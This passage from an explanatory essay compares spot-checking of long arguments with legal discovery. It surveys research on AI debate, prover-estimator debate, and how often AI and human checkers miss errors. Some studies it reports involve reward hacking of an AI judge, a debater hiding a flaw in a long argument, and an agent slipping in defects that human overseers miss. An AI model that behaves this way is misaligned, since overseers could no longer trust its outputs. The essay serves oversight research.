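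The honest debater can say only that there must be a mistake somewhere and that each step has a small chance of being wrong. But a dishonest critic could say the same about a sound argument. Length doesn't distinguish the bad argument either, since the honest arguments in these experiments were also long. Two had about 30 steps with less than half of the argument written out.

### What a random sample can settle

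If a person reads 300 of the 1,024 statements, chosen at random, and finds no false ones, they can be 95% confident that no more than eight of the 1,024 are false, an error rate below 1%.

If these were 1,024 separate decisions about documents, that would be an excellent result, because a mistake about one document would not make the other decisions less useful. But one false statement is enough to make the argument's conclusion wrong, and a sample of 300 has a 71% chance of missing it. To have a 95% chance of finding it, the person would have to read 973 of the 1,024 statements.

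The arithmetic resembles the earlier calculation for rare decisive documents, but a missed memo doesn't make the rest of a production false. Barnes and Christiano conclude that spot checks can settle an argument only if it is short enough for the checks to find a single flaw, or robust enough that it would take many flaws to make it wrong. The alternative is to check every step. A proof-checking program can do that for mathematics written in a formal language, but most legal, scientific and business arguments can't be written that way.

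*The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) concludes that any error rate above zero would make an AI system that writes papers unusable in mathematics. Its example is a hypothetical system that writes 100 mathematics papers a day, 99 of them correct. A mathematician could spend all day checking correct papers and still miss the bad one.

That goes too far, because researchers already work with a literature that contains mistakes. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes an AI tool that flagged 316 possible mistakes in 60 published AI papers. People confirmed 263 of them, an average of more than four per paper, though they considered only 86 substantive. A field can tolerate errors like these if few results depend on any one of them. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) includes tolerance of some errors among the four claims needed to argue that a system trained by debate is safe.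 Discovery also tolerates errors, since Rule 26(g) requires a reasonable inquiry rather than a perfect search.

### The reply: prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules so that an honest opponent no longer has to find the flaw:

1. Alice, the prover, states an answer, and Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that the answer to the question is yes.
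2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, then breaks the claim into a few smaller claims that are supposed to support it.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the smaller claims.
4. Alice gains if Bob's new probabilities show that she picked the right direction, and loses if they show the opposite.
5. Alice chooses one of the smaller claims, and they repeat the process until a person can judge what is left.

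Suppose one of ten smaller claims is false and neither Alice nor Bob knows which. Bob can give each a 10% chance of being false. Alice can't reliably show that any of these estimates is wrong, so she gains almost nothing by hiding the flaw. Bob needs more computing power than Alice, but not vastly more if each claim has only a few parts. The proven bound on Bob's computing power grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts, so it includes a factor of 512 for three parts and about a billion for ten.

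An honest Alice can win only if she can answer all the smaller claims herself and her argument is stable. Stability means that if each smaller claim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε, for some fairly small number ρ.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies find effective. About a quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to eliminate the majority, so ρ is 4. They say legal arguments, which also combine many pieces of uncertain evidence, will have a small ρ too. That is plausible for a case built on hundreds of emails, but less so for one that depends on a single memo.

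If a conclusion needs every one of its q parts to be true, ρ equals q. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that their method saves work over checking the full argument when ρ is much smaller than q, so it offers little help with arguments that fail if any one step is wrong. If no stable version of an argument exists, the method rejects it, even if it is correct. This protects the judge from a dishonest Alice but loses some true answers.

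An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability, and the July 2026 revision corrects it. The corrected theorem still doesn't show that ordinary training will teach AI systems to play this way.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried and failed to train small language models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, to play Alice and Bob on reading-comprehension questions. In the smallest model, Bob's accuracy stayed near 60%, and Alice barely changed her behaviour. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, Alice's smaller claims had little to do with the original one. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the theory and the training method, but the models' weakness is an equally good explanation. They also never tested arguments with hidden flaws, so their results don't show whether the method solves the problem it was designed for.

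Another form of debate training has worked better. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a 2026 post from Google DeepMind, researchers trained a single model on mathematics problems using an AI judge's scores. The scores kept rising, but the model's accuracy soon peaked and fell. Training two models to debate reduced this problem.

### What debate adds for a judge

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 arguing for opposite sides, and chose again. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, but hearing from only one side did not improve it.

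The gain is real, but 57.6% is close to the 50% expected from guessing. Each debate was also at most about 600 words long, so the study provides little evidence about arguments too long to read. Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%, though chance could explain the drop.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found a possible reason for such differences. A strong model solved programming or logic problems, a second copy of that model criticised the answers, and a weaker model judged them. Adding the critic helped in three of five pairs of models, mostly by stopping the judge from approving wrong answers. It helped only when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of repeating them.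 A single critique gave almost all the benefit, and further rounds added nothing measurable.

### How much AI checkers miss

An experimenter can measure recall by planting errors and counting how many a checker finds. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. The seven errors that every system missed were omissions, such as a deleted statement that the researchers had reported all their measures. A requesting party has the same difficulty noticing what is missing from a production, because the documents it receives may contain no trace of the missing ones.

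Litvak didn't measure how many of the other errors the systems reported were wrong, so combining the systems may also have increased the false alarms. *To Err Is Human* measured both precision (83.2%) and recall (60% on 90 planted mistakes) for its tool. Planted mistakes give a known total, but they may be easier or harder to find than the ones people and AI systems make naturally.

*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) used errors from real AI-written code. The study took 90 proposed fixes to a widely used web framework, all of which had passed a benchmark's ordinary tests. Stricter tests and a manual check sorted them into 55 wrong fixes and 35 correct ones. Three Claude models reviewed every fix at three levels of effort, and could run the code and write their own tests.

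The models accepted wrong fixes in 290 of 495 reviews, or 59%. They rejected correct fixes in only 27 of 315 reviews. More effort helped, but even at the best setting they accepted 45% of the wrong fixes. Some of the 55 fixes counted as wrong may not have been, because for 32 of them the original bug report may not have required what the stricter test checked.

The sample also contained far more wrong fixes than a typical batch. Shen and colleagues estimate that about 17% of fixes that pass the ordinary tests are wrong. If a reviewer accepted 45% of those wrong fixes and rejected 9% of the correct ones, about 9% of the accepted fixes would still be wrong. That is a useful improvement, down from 17%, but the error rate is still too high to treat approval as proof that a fix is correct.

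Companies may also choose to miss more errors in return for fewer false alarms. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe an AI reviewer that checks every proposed code change at OpenAI. They accepted lower recall because engineers ignore a tool that wastes their time with false alarms. They measured recall only on bugs that people had already confirmed from an earlier AI reviewer's comments, so they can't tell from that figure how many bugs both reviewers missed, just as a lawyer can't calculate recall from the selected documents alone.

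### What the human checker sees

People who oversee AI work can be as overconfident as the lawyers in the 1985 keyword test. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes introduced defects with no visible sign of failure. Participants who missed the defects were often highly confident. Some ran only general checks that couldn't have exposed the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misread it.

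AI help can make human checking better or worse, depending on what it shows the checker. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, gave people an AI assistant for checking facts in AI-written answers. The assistant improved their accuracy, but they relied on it too much when it showed its verdict, explanation and confidence. Their trust was better placed when it showed only search results and evidence. A person checking a sample of AI work should therefore probably see the evidence and record a judgment before seeing the AI's verdict, much as a blind reviewer does in discovery.
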